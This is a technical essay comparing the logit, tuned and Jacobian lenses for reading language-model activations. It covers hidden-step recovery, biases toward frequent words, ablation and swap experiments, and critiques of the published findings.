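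A detector can therefore work well without a faithful readout, as long as the readout's numbers differ between normal and injected prompts. If someone relabelled the lens's output so that it printed "no" wherever it now prints "yes", the detectors would find the same outliers and earn the same scores, even with every label wrong. That may be fine for someone who only wants an alarm, but the wrong labels would badly mislead an investigator who wants to know what the injected instruction made the model compute.

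### Reading ahead of the model

The main objection to the tuned lens is that a map trained to predict the output may reflect what the remaining layers will compute. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) made this objection early and clearly in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They asked whether Llama-2, a family of models trained mostly on English, passes through English when working in other languages. One task was to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. With the logit lens, no suitable word appeared in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English "flower" then rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word became more probable than "flower" only near the end.

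They rejected the tuned lens for this work because its training would "optimize away" the English they were looking for. The final output is Chinese, so a map that turns "flower" into the Chinese word scores better than one that leaves it in English. How much this happens should depend on the training text. In mostly English text, an activation that represents the concept of a flower usually precedes the word "flower", so the map would have to pick up a separate sign that the answer should be in Chinese.

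An affine map is simple, but it can combine signs of this kind. Suppose that on the champagne prompt one part of the activation represents France and another represents a request for a capital city. A fixed matrix might turn the first part into 2 points each for "Paris", "euro" and "French", and the second into 2 points each for "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Berlin". "Paris" then has 4 points and the other four words have 2 each, so softmax over these five words gives "Paris" 65 percent. The lens has combined France and the request by adding scores, which the model may not yet have done at this layer. Training favours such a map because a readout that puts "France" first incurs a large KL penalty, as readout B did.

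Work on factual recall gives evidence for this worry. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for affine maps that go from a subject such as "Miles Davis" to an answer such as "trumpet". They built one map for each of 47 relations, using eight examples to approximate the model's own layers. For 48 percent of the relations, the map recovered the model's answer for most subjects. They call this rate faithfulness, but in the terms used here it is next-token agreement. The method worked poorly for other relations, such as a company's chief executive. So one affine step can often replace many layers of retrieval. A tuned lens has only one map per layer for all relations, so it can't do this as precisely, but it is trained to come as close as it can.

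One defense of the tuned lens is that it is accurate because the answer it prints is already in the activation. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) partly supports this. Its probes mapped a subject's activation directly to the answer's row in the unembedding, and they worked on subjects absent from their training data. For facts about people, the best layer's mean reciprocal rank was 0.69, where 1 means the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 is the score if it always ranks second. For films it was 0.44. But a subject's activation holds many facts at once. For Miles Davis, it may hold both "trumpet" and a birthplace that is just as easy to decode. A lens that prints only the fact the model is about to state can make it look as if the model has already selected that fact.

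On unusual prompts, the tuned lens can give a middle-layer readout that differs from the output, because its maps are trained on average text. Belrose and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments with deliberately wrong examples on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens had been too unreliable to use. On a sentence-comparison task, the accuracy of the tuned lens's readout peaked at a fairly early layer and then fell to chance by the final one. This is encouraging for anyone looking for knowledge that the model fails to express, but the experiments only tested competing answers. A hidden step such as France isn't a candidate answer, and Gurnee and colleagues, who call the tuned lens's objective "correlational rather than causal", found that the lens tends to skip such steps.

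The tuned lens is better suited to studying how a model's predictions approach its final output. Belrose and colleagues used it to measure the layer after which Pythia 12B's top answer stops changing. Questions whose answers settled in later layers also tended to be ones the model had taken longer to learn during training, and this correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) examines whether chat models settle on their predictions in later layers than their base models do. It treats tuned-lens curves as estimates and checks them against the logit lens and against measures that don't refer to the final output.

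*Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), which uses tuned lenses to follow how a model adapts to different kinds of prompt, says that the lenses measure available information without identifying the computation the model uses. Barez and colleagues describe both the logit lens and the tuned lens as primarily decoding tools, of little use for intervention.

### Image tokens

The final output is an even stranger target at positions where the model has no next word to predict. Many systems that accept images cut a picture into patches, turn each patch into a vector and feed the vectors to a language model as if they were tokens. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well different lenses put these vectors into words as they pass through the layers. The language models were frozen, and only a small network connecting the image to the model was trained. It was trained on captions,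 so training never required any particular output at the position of an image patch.

Krojer and colleagues trained tuned lenses on the image positions of 2,000 pictures, using the same KL objective. They chose the three combinations of language model and image encoder where the logit lens had done worst and the one where it had done best. GPT-5 then judged whether any of a readout's top five words related to the patch or to the rest of the picture. The table gives the percentage of patches that passed, averaged over layers.

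| Method | OLMo-7B with CLIP | Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 34.3 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Tuned lens | 25.2 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| LatentLens | 72.3 | 74.3 | 77.4 | 62.3 |

The tuned lens was worse than the logit lens on three of the four pairs and better by less than two points on the fourth. For OLMo, tuning helped in the early layers, but in layers 24 to 31 the share of interpretable patches fell by 31 to 44 points.

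One explanation is that training worked, and brought the tuned lens closer to a final output that has little to do with the picture. Even the logit lens showed some pull towards the next word, giving "potato" for a patch that showed the printed word "couch". Another possible explanation is that training went wrong. The maps were trained on about 1.15 million image tokens, far fewer than the 65 million text tokens in the original recipe. The collapse in the last layers is also odd, because the maps start out as the logit lens and have little to correct there. The interpretability scores can't separate these explanations, because they don't measure how close each map came to the final output.

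The third method, LatentLens, does not use the unembedding or the final output. It compares the activation with stored activations from about three million short picture descriptions and returns the words whose activations are most similar. Its much higher scores show that the image activations resemble those of relevant words, so the low scores of the other two lenses don't mean that the activations were unreadable. But the judge, GPT-5, checked whether the words suit the picture, which tests plausibility. It agreed with human annotators 84 percent of the time, but neither GPT-5 nor the annotators could see what the model did with a patch, and Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied whether their interpretations affect the model's behaviour.

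## Common words in early layers: good scores without reading the input

A tuned lens is trained to minimize KL divergence, and it can achieve much of the reduction without using the activation, by giving the same probabilities for every text. In early layers, where the activation may do little to help predict the next token, the tuned lens could be doing mostly this.

### The best guess without the input

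Let p_x be the model's final output for input x, p̄ the average of these outputs over a large sample of text, and q a readout that ignores the input. Since ln(p_x/q) = ln(p_x/p̄) + ln(p̄/q), the readout's average score splits into two terms:

E[ KL(p_x || q) ] = E[ KL(p_x || p̄) ] + KL(p̄ || q)

Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q equals p̄ and positive otherwise, so the best blind readout is the average output distribution, p̄. Its score is the remaining term, E[ KL(p_x || p̄) ]. This is the mutual information between the input and a next token drawn from the model's output distribution, which measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty, on average, about which token the model will produce.

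Information theorists call this identity the golden formula. *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) credits it to Csiszár and Körner, and *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) proves that no other fixed distribution does as well as the average.

Suppose the vocabulary is {the, Paris, blue} and a model receives two contexts equally often, one about travel and one about paint. The table lists the word probabilities in the order the, Paris, blue.

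| | Travel | Paint | Agreement | Average KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.4) | | |
| Constant readout | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 100% | 0.28 nats |
| Naming readout | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0% | 0.80 nats |

The constant readout's only penalty is for halving the probability of the distinguishing word, which adds 0.4 × ln 2, or about 0.28 nats. In the travel context, the naming readout loses 0.6 × ln 6 on "the" and regains 0.4 × ln 2 on "Paris", for a total penalty of about 0.80 nats. The constant readout scores far better on both criteria, but only the naming readout would let someone tell the two contexts apart.

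A trained lens that could distinguish the contexts would do better than either, because it could learn to give the model's exact output and score zero. If a readout scores below the mutual information, it must use the input, because no constant readout can score that low. A readout that scores higher may still use the input, as the naming readout shows.

### Frequent words at the first layer

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found readouts in real models that look a lot like the constant one. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and read every layer with the tuned lenses that Belrose's team published. They then sorted each layer's top tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up 23 to 25 percent of the text.

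At the first layer of Pythia, one of these ten tokens was the top token in more than 75 percent of readouts, compared with 33 percent of the model's final predictions. The final layer's top token differed from almost 80 percent of these early top tokens. When the first layer's top token was outside the thousand most common tokens, the final layer's top token was different nearly every time.

Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that the model makes an initial guess in its early layers and refines it later. Early layers have gathered little context through attention, and they come before the middle layers that store much of the model's factual knowledge. With so little information, the best strategy is to predict common words, and Gupta and colleagues argue that training leads the model to do this.

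The derivation above confirms that this is the best policy, but it applies to the lens as much as to the model. A lens that can't extract anything useful from an activation will also learn to output the average distribution. Training pushes the lens toward this more directly than it pushes the model, because it scores the lens's prediction at layer 1 but only the model's final output.

### Two checks on the lens

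Gupta and colleagues saw this problem and ran two checks. In one, they averaged the probability that the tuned lens gave each token in the vocabulary across all passages, did the same for the logit lens, and compared both with the final layer's averages. In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's averages matched the final layer's, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little probability in early layers. They concluded that the tuned lens does not add probability to frequent tokens.

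That conclusion is correct, but the constant readout in the example would pass the same check, because its average probabilities also match those of the final output. Training pushes the tuned lens towards such a match whatever the activation contains. A readout can also match these averages and still put common words first too often. If "the" has an average probability of 5 percent and no other token has a higher average, a constant readout gives "the" only 5 percent but ranks it first at every position.

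For the other check, they retrained the lens after reducing the contribution of "the" to the KL loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" makes up 4 to 5 percent of the text, so this gave it about as much influence on training as a token ranked between 101 and 1,000 in frequency. If the loss had caused the effect, "the" should have become about as rare in the readouts as tokens of that rank. In Pythia's early layers, it was still the second most frequent top token.

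This is better evidence, and it counts against a simple version of the worry. Suppose a lens ignored the input and could set each token's probability freely. If the cut multiplies the term for "the" in the KL sum by 0.001, the best probability for "the" would fall from about 5 percent to about 0.005 percent, and the word would no longer rank first.

But a tuned lens can't set each probability freely. Its bias is a single vector of a few thousand numbers, which has to serve about 50,000 tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied a similar vector, the bias in the model's own final normalization. In GPT-2 small, they compared its inner product with each token's output vector to the token's frequency and found a rank correlation of 0.78. When they removed the bias, the KL divergence between the model's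 average prediction and the word frequencies of its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83. (In the two largest versions of GPT-2 it rose only to 0.17.)

One direction can raise or lower the logits of common words together. A lens that learns to raise the logits of "of", "and" and the comma would probably raise that of "the" as well, even if "the" has little weight in the loss. Reducing the loss weight of all common words at once would be a harder test.

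Gupta and colleagues also argue that if the common words were an artefact of the loss, they would dominate at every layer, because each layer's lens has the same loss, but they dominate only in the early layers. The derivation predicts this pattern even if the model makes no guess. A lens's output stays close to the average when the lens can extract little about the next token, and moves away from it as later activations provide more information.

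Some of their evidence that early layers lack context doesn't depend on the lens. While Pythia was answering a multiple-choice question with options A to D, they replaced the activation at the answer position with one from a question about whether a text was positive or negative. The model still tended to answer with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The early activation evidently didn't yet determine what kind of answer the model would give, but this doesn't show that it contained a guess at a common word.

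### The learned bias in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee's team analyzed the components of the tuned lens in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The relevant results come from layers 0 to 33, before the range in which the team's own Jacobian lens gives coherent words. Apart from the bias, each lens assigns every token a direction in the activation. The logit lens and tuned lens directions were closely aligned, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.9, but the two lenses almost never had the same top token.

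The two readouts differed almost entirely because of the tuned lens's learned bias, which is the same for every text. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the bias, the KL divergence between the readouts fell to nearly zero, so the tuned lens's matrix was having almost no effect. They concluded that the tuned lens is "ignoring the input" at these layers.

This goes a little further than the result. If the matrix A is the identity, the tuned lens computes

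softmax( W_U norm( h + b ) )

and h is still in the formula. The improvement over the logit lens is blind, but the readout itself is blind only if b is large enough to drown out h. There is also a question about training. Since A starts as the identity, a matrix that training had barely moved would look the same as one for which there was nothing to learn.

In Pythia, at least, the early readouts must depend on the input in some way. A constant readout would have the same top token at every position, but Gupta and colleagues found several different top tokens, and up to a quarter of the first layer's top tokens were outside the ten most common.

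A likely candidate is the current token. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 and Pythia models that predict the next token from the current one alone. They froze each model's weights and trained a mask that set as many weights as possible to zero while keeping these predictions. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 percent of the non-embedding weights were enough to produce token surprisals (negative log probabilities) that had a correlation of 0.959 with those from the true bigram statistics. The first layer's MLP contained the largest share of these weights.

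The model also depends on these weights. When Chang and Bergen removed them from the full model, it wrote incoherent text that repeated a single frequent token, while removing a random set of the same size and layout had almost no effect. The first layer therefore produces something that depends on the input and helps with prediction. Some of the common words in early readouts may be reasonable predictions of this kind, since "the" often follows "in".

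Their results also suggest that the matrix should matter in these models. They fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the final activations and measured how far each map rotated them. In GPT-2 large, the median rotation fell from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees after the first layer. A 46-degree rotation is still far from the identity, so Gurnee's finding may not carry over from Claude to GPT-2 or Pythia.

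### Whether the findings conflict

Gupta and colleagues counted which tokens came first, and Gurnee and colleagues traced where the lens's improvement came from, in a different model. The measurements are compatible because we would expect a lens that improves mainly through its bias to print common words.

The interpretations do conflict. The bias is in the lens, so when the lens ranks "the" first, we can't conclude that the layer predicted "the". A comparison in the appendix to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* supports this. When Gupta and colleagues read the same early layers with the logit lens, which has no learned correction, most of the top tokens were outside the thousand most common. They reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers, but it also means that the common words appear only with a correction trained on the final output.

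Language models do seem to fall back on word frequency when they are uncertain. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the less confident Pythia 410M is, the closer its output tends to be to the token frequencies in its training text. They traced part of this to individual neurons that push the output towards or away from those frequencies. However, they looked for these neurons in the last layer, and the bias that Kobayashi and colleagues studied comes after that layer. In BERT, the vectors just before that bias had almost no component along its direction. A model can therefore add word frequencies at the end without having represented them at layer 1.

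### Controls for a blind guess

The most direct test of whether the full lens reads the input would be to train a bias-only lens, softmax(W_U norm(b)), on the same loss. The bias-only lens doesn't use the activation, so if it scored as well as the full lens at layer 1, the full lens would be gaining nothing from the activation there. Belrose and colleagues introduced an intermediate version that keeps the activation h and learns only b, which tests whether the matrix helps but not whether the lens reads the input. The result in Claude implies that the intermediate version would do about as well as the full lens in early layers, but we can't infer from it how the bias-only lens would do.

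Even without training anything, researchers could report how far a score is from the average distribution's score. Accuracy scores need a similar baseline. Balogh (2026) reports in *Darkness Visible* that in the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the top-token accuracy of both lenses rises by only about 1 to 2 percentage points per layer. By Gupta's count, always guessing "the" would score about 4 to 5 percent on Wikipedia text, which is as much as the lenses gain over several of these layers.

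Shuffling would detect whether a readout uses the input, even if its score is poor. The experimenter gives the lens an activation from another text and compares the readout with the model's output on the original text. In the example, swapping the two contexts leaves the constant readout at 0.28 nats but raises the naming readout from 0.80 to 1.63. If the experimenter shuffles only among positions with the same current token, any remaining increase must come from something earlier in the text. This would also show whether an early layer holds more than a two-word guess.

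Dividing each token's probability by its average probability across the same lens's readouts shows which words depend on the input. For the constant readout, every ratio is 1. For the naming readout in the travel context, the ratio is 1.0 for "the", 1.8 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "blue", so "Paris" stands out. The method needs a large sample because a rare token with a tiny average can get a high ratio by chance.

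If Pythia's common words appeared just as often with the bias-only lens and shuffling did not affect them, the lens would be supplying them. If they depended on the current token, the first layer would be making a simple prediction, as Chang and Bergen's work suggests. Neither result would show that later layers start from a guess at common words and refine it. To show that, someone would have to remove the word-frequency direction from early activations and find that this worsens the later layers' predictions more than removing a random direction of similar size does.

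## The Jacobian lens, judged by hidden steps and by intervention

The Jacobian lens measures how a model's outputs would change if an activation changed slightly, whereas the tuned lens learns which outputs usually follow an activation. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, listed from smallest to largest.

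Suppose an experimenter adds a tiny vector to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The remaining layers pass the change on, and attention carries some of it to later tokens, so the final-layer vectors shift at position t and at later positions t′. For a small enough change, each shift equals a matrix multiplied by the added vector. This matrix, the Jacobian, lists how much each number in the final vector changes per unit change in each number of the activation. The lens averages it over prompts, over positions t, and over present and later positions t′:

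J(ℓ) = E[ ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, multiply it by this average and continue as in the logit lens:

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax( W_U norm( J(ℓ) h(ℓ) ) )

The logit lens is the Jacobian lens with J set to the identity matrix. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* checked this numerically and got exactly the same output from both.

The procedure has no training target. It uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text that resembles training data. For each sequence, software runs the model forwards once, then backwards once for every number in the final vector. If that vector has 1,600 numbers, as in GPT-2, the procedure would need 1.6 million backward passes, although they can be run in batches. Ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses, and more text brought modest gains. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last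 layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts.

The tutorial *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In lower layers, the logit lens gave ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not", and "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top. "Spiders" would be an odd next word after "has", but it names the intermediate step between spinning webs and having legs.

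### Why a Jacobian differs from a regression

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, explains why the Jacobian lens should work better than the tuned lens, which he treats as a kind of regression. If an activation represents basketball, a regression gives the best guess about the final layer in contexts that involve basketball, and that guess includes whatever the later layers tend to compute from basketball. A Jacobian gives the effect of representing basketball very slightly more strongly. That change is too small to switch later computations on or off, so the readout should mostly contain what the activation already holds.

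For example, suppose an activation carries a France signal that is 0 or 1, equally often. Each unit of the signal adds 1 point to the score for "France". A later layer also adds 5 points to "Paris", but through a switch that turns on gradually as the signal rises from 0.4 to 0.6. "Paris" scores 5 points more when the signal is 1 than when it is 0, so a regression translates the signal as "Paris" 5, "France" 1. The Jacobian measures the effect of a small nudge at 0 or at 1, which doesn't move the signal into the switch's range, so it translates the signal as "France" 1, "Paris" 0.

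The contrast depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, point out that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a result called Stein's lemma makes the average Jacobian of a function f equal to the least-squares regression slope:

E[ J_f(h) ] = Cov( f(h), h ) Cov(h)⁻¹

Suppose the France signal is bell-shaped instead, with its mean and standard deviation both still 0.5. About 16 percent of activations then fall within the switch, where the slope is 25, and both methods give "Paris" about 4 points. The Jacobian would then skip ahead to "Paris", as the regression does.

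Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reply that activations in language models are known to be non-Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The equality therefore fails in practice, and Nanda's contrast can still hold. But it holds because of where activations happen to lie relative to the model's switches, not simply because one method is causal and the other correlational.

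Averaging has a cost of its own. If a direction raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it matters in every context. Ostrow and colleagues express the lens's response to a direction v of length 1 as a product:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect on the final vectors, ρ_τ is its consistency across later positions, and ρ_c is its consistency across contexts. Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. In four open models, the lens's leading directions were more consistent than random ones. The lens should therefore be good at finding a document's topic, which affects many later words in a similar way. It should be worse at finding a concept whose effect depends on a rule given earlier in the prompt, such as "today is opposite day", even if the model relies on that concept.

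### Six sets of hidden steps

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: two-hop facts, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming poetry, associations and typos. For each prompt, they chose in advance a hidden step and one token position at which to look for it. A lens recovers the step at k if the word for that step is among the lens's top k tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of steps the lens recovers.

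They plotted pass@k against log k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens which always ranks the hidden step first would score 1. If k runs from 1 to K, a step whose best rank is r contributes

1 − ln(r) / ln(K)

With K = 100, a step that ranks first earns 1, one that ranks tenth earns 0.5, and one that ranks hundredth earns nothing.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop facts and associations but substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry.

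One two-hop prompt, whose answer is "red", shows how the lenses differ. In the Jacobian lens, "color" appeared first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58 (the paper numbers layers as percentages of the model's depth). The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and listed "Mars" in some layers, but lower in its ranking.

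The tuned lens was at a particular disadvantage on associations and poetry. The readout position there was a period or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the content, and the tuned lens is trained to predict that token. On a poetry prompt, its top readout was whitespace. A near-zero score at such a position shows that other tokens outrank the hidden step, but the tuned lens may still have a direction for it.

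Taking the best rank at any layer also favours a readout that changes with depth. A lens that ranks several different words first across the layers has more chances to include the right one than a lens that ranks "red" first through most of the network. The score does not depend on whether the right word appears at a sensible depth.

The score measures recall and does not penalize wrong words. Gurnee and colleagues say that they couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some positions and layers, and that they haven't measured this systematically. In one useful check for false alarms, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about an old painting, and "orange" topped the readout across a range of layers. Words related to the target concept almost never reached the top when the concept wasn't mentioned. But mentioning it put them there on most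 trials, and telling the model to focus on it raised the rate only slightly. So the lens doesn't cleanly separate what the model is working on from what it has recently read.

### Future tokens or causes?

The Jacobian lens differs from the tuned lens in two ways. It measures causal effects instead of correlations, and it includes effects on later tokens, which the tuned lens's training leaves out. The second difference could account for much of the Jacobian lens's lead, because a hidden step is often something the model may mention soon but not immediately. After "Michael Jordan", for example, the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but a later one may well be.

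Gurnee and colleagues tested versions of the lens that count only the effect at the same position. Nanda notes that these versions scored only mildly better than the logit lens, and concludes that effects on future tokens explain most of the gap between the full lens and the logit lens. He adds that Gurnee and colleagues report visibly better readouts from these versions than from the logit lens in earlier layers. The score may not reflect this improvement because it uses only the best layer, and the hidden step often persists into late layers, where the logit lens works.

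Results from another model, Qwen3-8B, are less clear-cut. Yan and colleagues counted the layer and position combinations where a hidden step was among the top ten tokens. The ordinary Jacobian lens averaged 18.7 per prompt across the six kinds of task. Using only same-position effects gave 17.1, and using only effects on later positions gave 15.0. Keeping the 20 percent of position pairs with the strongest effects raised the count to 22.1, which suggests that many of the pairs in the ordinary average add mostly noise. The same-position version lost little here, but this count rises with every layer and position where a word appears, while a single appearance is enough for pass@k.

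To separate causes from future tokens, someone could fit a regression that predicts the final vectors at later positions and compare it with the Jacobian lens on the same prompts. The nearest existing comparison comes from Gurnee and colleagues' template lens, which they built for words of more than one token. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The lens direction for a word w is

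t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ ( μ(w) − μ )

where μ(w) is the average activation at the end of those passages, μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that stabilizes the inverse. The formula uses correlations only. On a benchmark of 50 two-hop prompts, the template lens was nonetheless slightly better than the Jacobian lens at recovering hidden steps and slightly worse at swaps.

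A correlational method can therefore find hidden steps, so correlation alone can't explain the tuned lens's failure. Part of the template lens's success may come from its word list, which has no line breaks or punctuation to displace the hidden step. The template lens also shares some of the tuned lens's weakness, since it sometimes jumps to the answer in early layers.

### Ablating and swapping hidden steps

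Recovering a hidden step is at most evidence that the activation contains it. To test whether the model uses the step, Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's direction for it. On the two-hop prompts, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as ablating the logit or tuned lens's direction.

The definition of the lens favours it in this test. If w is a token's row in the unembedding, then the lens's direction for that token, leaving out normalization, is

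v = Jᵀ w

Multiplying by Jᵀ amplifies the parts of the vector to which later layers respond strongly. Removing a direction built this way should therefore change the output more, whether or not the direction captures the hidden step.

A control in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the small model Minerva-7B, shows that the size of the change in output is not enough to judge an intervention. Intervening along the target token's Jacobian direction produced 11 corrections. Intervening along a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the true token's direction produced none, although the true token's direction disturbed the output as much as the target's.

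A swap is a more specific test because it should produce a particular new answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time choosing a random alternative from the same category. The answer implied by the new hidden step ranked first on 54 percent of trials for Haiku 4.5 and on 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along the other two lenses' directions succeeded much less often in all three models.

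Circularity is a weaker objection here. By definition, the direction for "ant" tends to raise the score of "ant", but the definition doesn't imply that it should raise "6" when the question is about legs, or change the answer in some other way when the question is about something else. The two directions might still carry some of the answer, though the earlier timing of the hidden-step swaps is evidence against this.

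The success rate was lower in a broader test, in which Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words across 16 kinds of prompt, such as those asking for a country's capital or language. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, and most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction.

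Those failures don't rule out that the model uses number concepts, since it may represent small numbers along different directions from the ones the lens assigns to their tokens. Nanda expects errors in the directions to matter more for intervention than for reading, because ablating an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, and steering along it also adds the error to the activation.

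When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens readout first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Researchers need little guesswork about what the hidden steps should be in this problem. Gurnee and colleagues also intervened at different depths, using vectors made without the lens from average differences between activations, and found effects in the same ranges of layers. Because this separate method gave the same order, the order is unlikely to come from the way the lens is built.

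*J-Space* also reports a wider ablation, which removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position over a range of layers. It spared the directions for the model's own ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply delete the answer. The heaviest version reduced reported performance on a controlled multi-hop task almost to zero, while many routine next-token predictions survived. Stronger or later ablations could also make the text less coherent, so the damage was not confined to reasoning.

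### The worst predictor of the next token

The order reverses for KL divergence, which the tuned lens is trained to minimize. The tuned lens therefore had the lowest KL divergence at every depth, while the Jacobian lens had the highest through most of the network, higher even than the uncorrected logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect". They didn't design the lens to anticipate the output, and their other tests suggest that the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal or drive the computation behind it. Readouts A and B showed the same pattern on the champagne prompt, and here it appears across whole sets of prompts.

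Noise would score badly too, so the defense works only because the Jacobian lens also recovers hidden steps and swapping those steps changes the model's answers.

The lenses differ most between layers 38 and 58, where the Jacobian lens begins to recover hidden steps that the logit lens mostly misses. Below about layer 33, the readouts from all three lenses mean little. The logit lens catches up from about layer 62 to layer 92, and in the last few layers all three converge on the next token. Someone who reads only late layers would therefore gain little from the Jacobian lens.

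### Inside and outside the lens's space

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a large enough combination of lens directions could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and require their weights to be positive. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. Any vector can then be split into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

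The experimenters used this split to test which part of a concept the model relies on when reporting it. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. If it had chosen soccer, they swapped in a sport outside its ten most likely answers, such as rugby. The test covered 14 categories, and a swap counted as a success if the new item reached the model's top five outputs.

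For comparison, they also made a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the combination of 16 lens directions closest to it and a remainder, scaled all the edits to the same size, and repeated the swaps.

| What they swapped | New item reached the top five |
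|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% |

The inside part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance, which here means its squared length. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that this part makes the concept available for the model to report.

Some of this result follows from the way they made the split. Let r be the remainder and v one of the lens directions in the fit. In the best fit, v · r must be zero, because otherwise a different weight on v would bring the combination closer to the original vector. Since v = Jᵀ w,

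w · (J r) = v · r = 0

J r is the average first-order effect of adding the outside part, r, and w · (J r) is the resulting change in a token's score before normalization. "Rugby" is probably one of the 16 tokens in the fit for rugby. If so, the outside part has no average first-order effect on that token's score, and the experiment tests whether the outside part makes the model say "Rugby".

The result was still not guaranteed, because the algorithm only approximates the best fit, and because the experiment makes large edits in a particular context, where the later layers could respond differently from their average. The 5 percent success rate shows that they mostly didn't. But the result is less surprising than the contrast between 93 percent of the variance and 5 percent of the swaps suggests.

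The inside part has 6.5 percent of the squared length, so it has about a quarter of the length (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), while the outside part has about 97 percent. Making the two edits equally large therefore strengthens the inside part almost fourfold relative to the outside part. The 59 percent measures how sensitive the model is to the inside part, not how much that part contributes at its natural strength. Scaling doesn't explain why the outside part has so little effect. In a related experiment, the researchers added a concept to the activations and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The outside part produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

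The small share of variance is also not remarkable in itself. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the averaging selects can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance in activations. Variance depends on how much the activations differ along a direction, while the lens measures how strongly later layers respond to it, so a part of the activation that barely varies can still have a large effect.

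Gurnee and colleagues also applied the same split to hidden steps, which gives better evidence. For 90 two-hop prompts, they averaged activations over several prompts that imply the same hidden step and subtracted the average for all the steps. The part inside the J-space, typically 10 to 15 percent of the variance, changed the answer as predicted on 61 percent of trials, about the same as the lens directions themselves (60 percent). The part outside the J-space did so on 28 percent.

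Success now depends on the score of the answer rather than the score of the concept's name, so the construction no longer determines the outcome. The higher figure for the part outside the J-space is consistent with this. The model can evidently use information from outside the J-space, at least when an experimenter artificially strengthens it.

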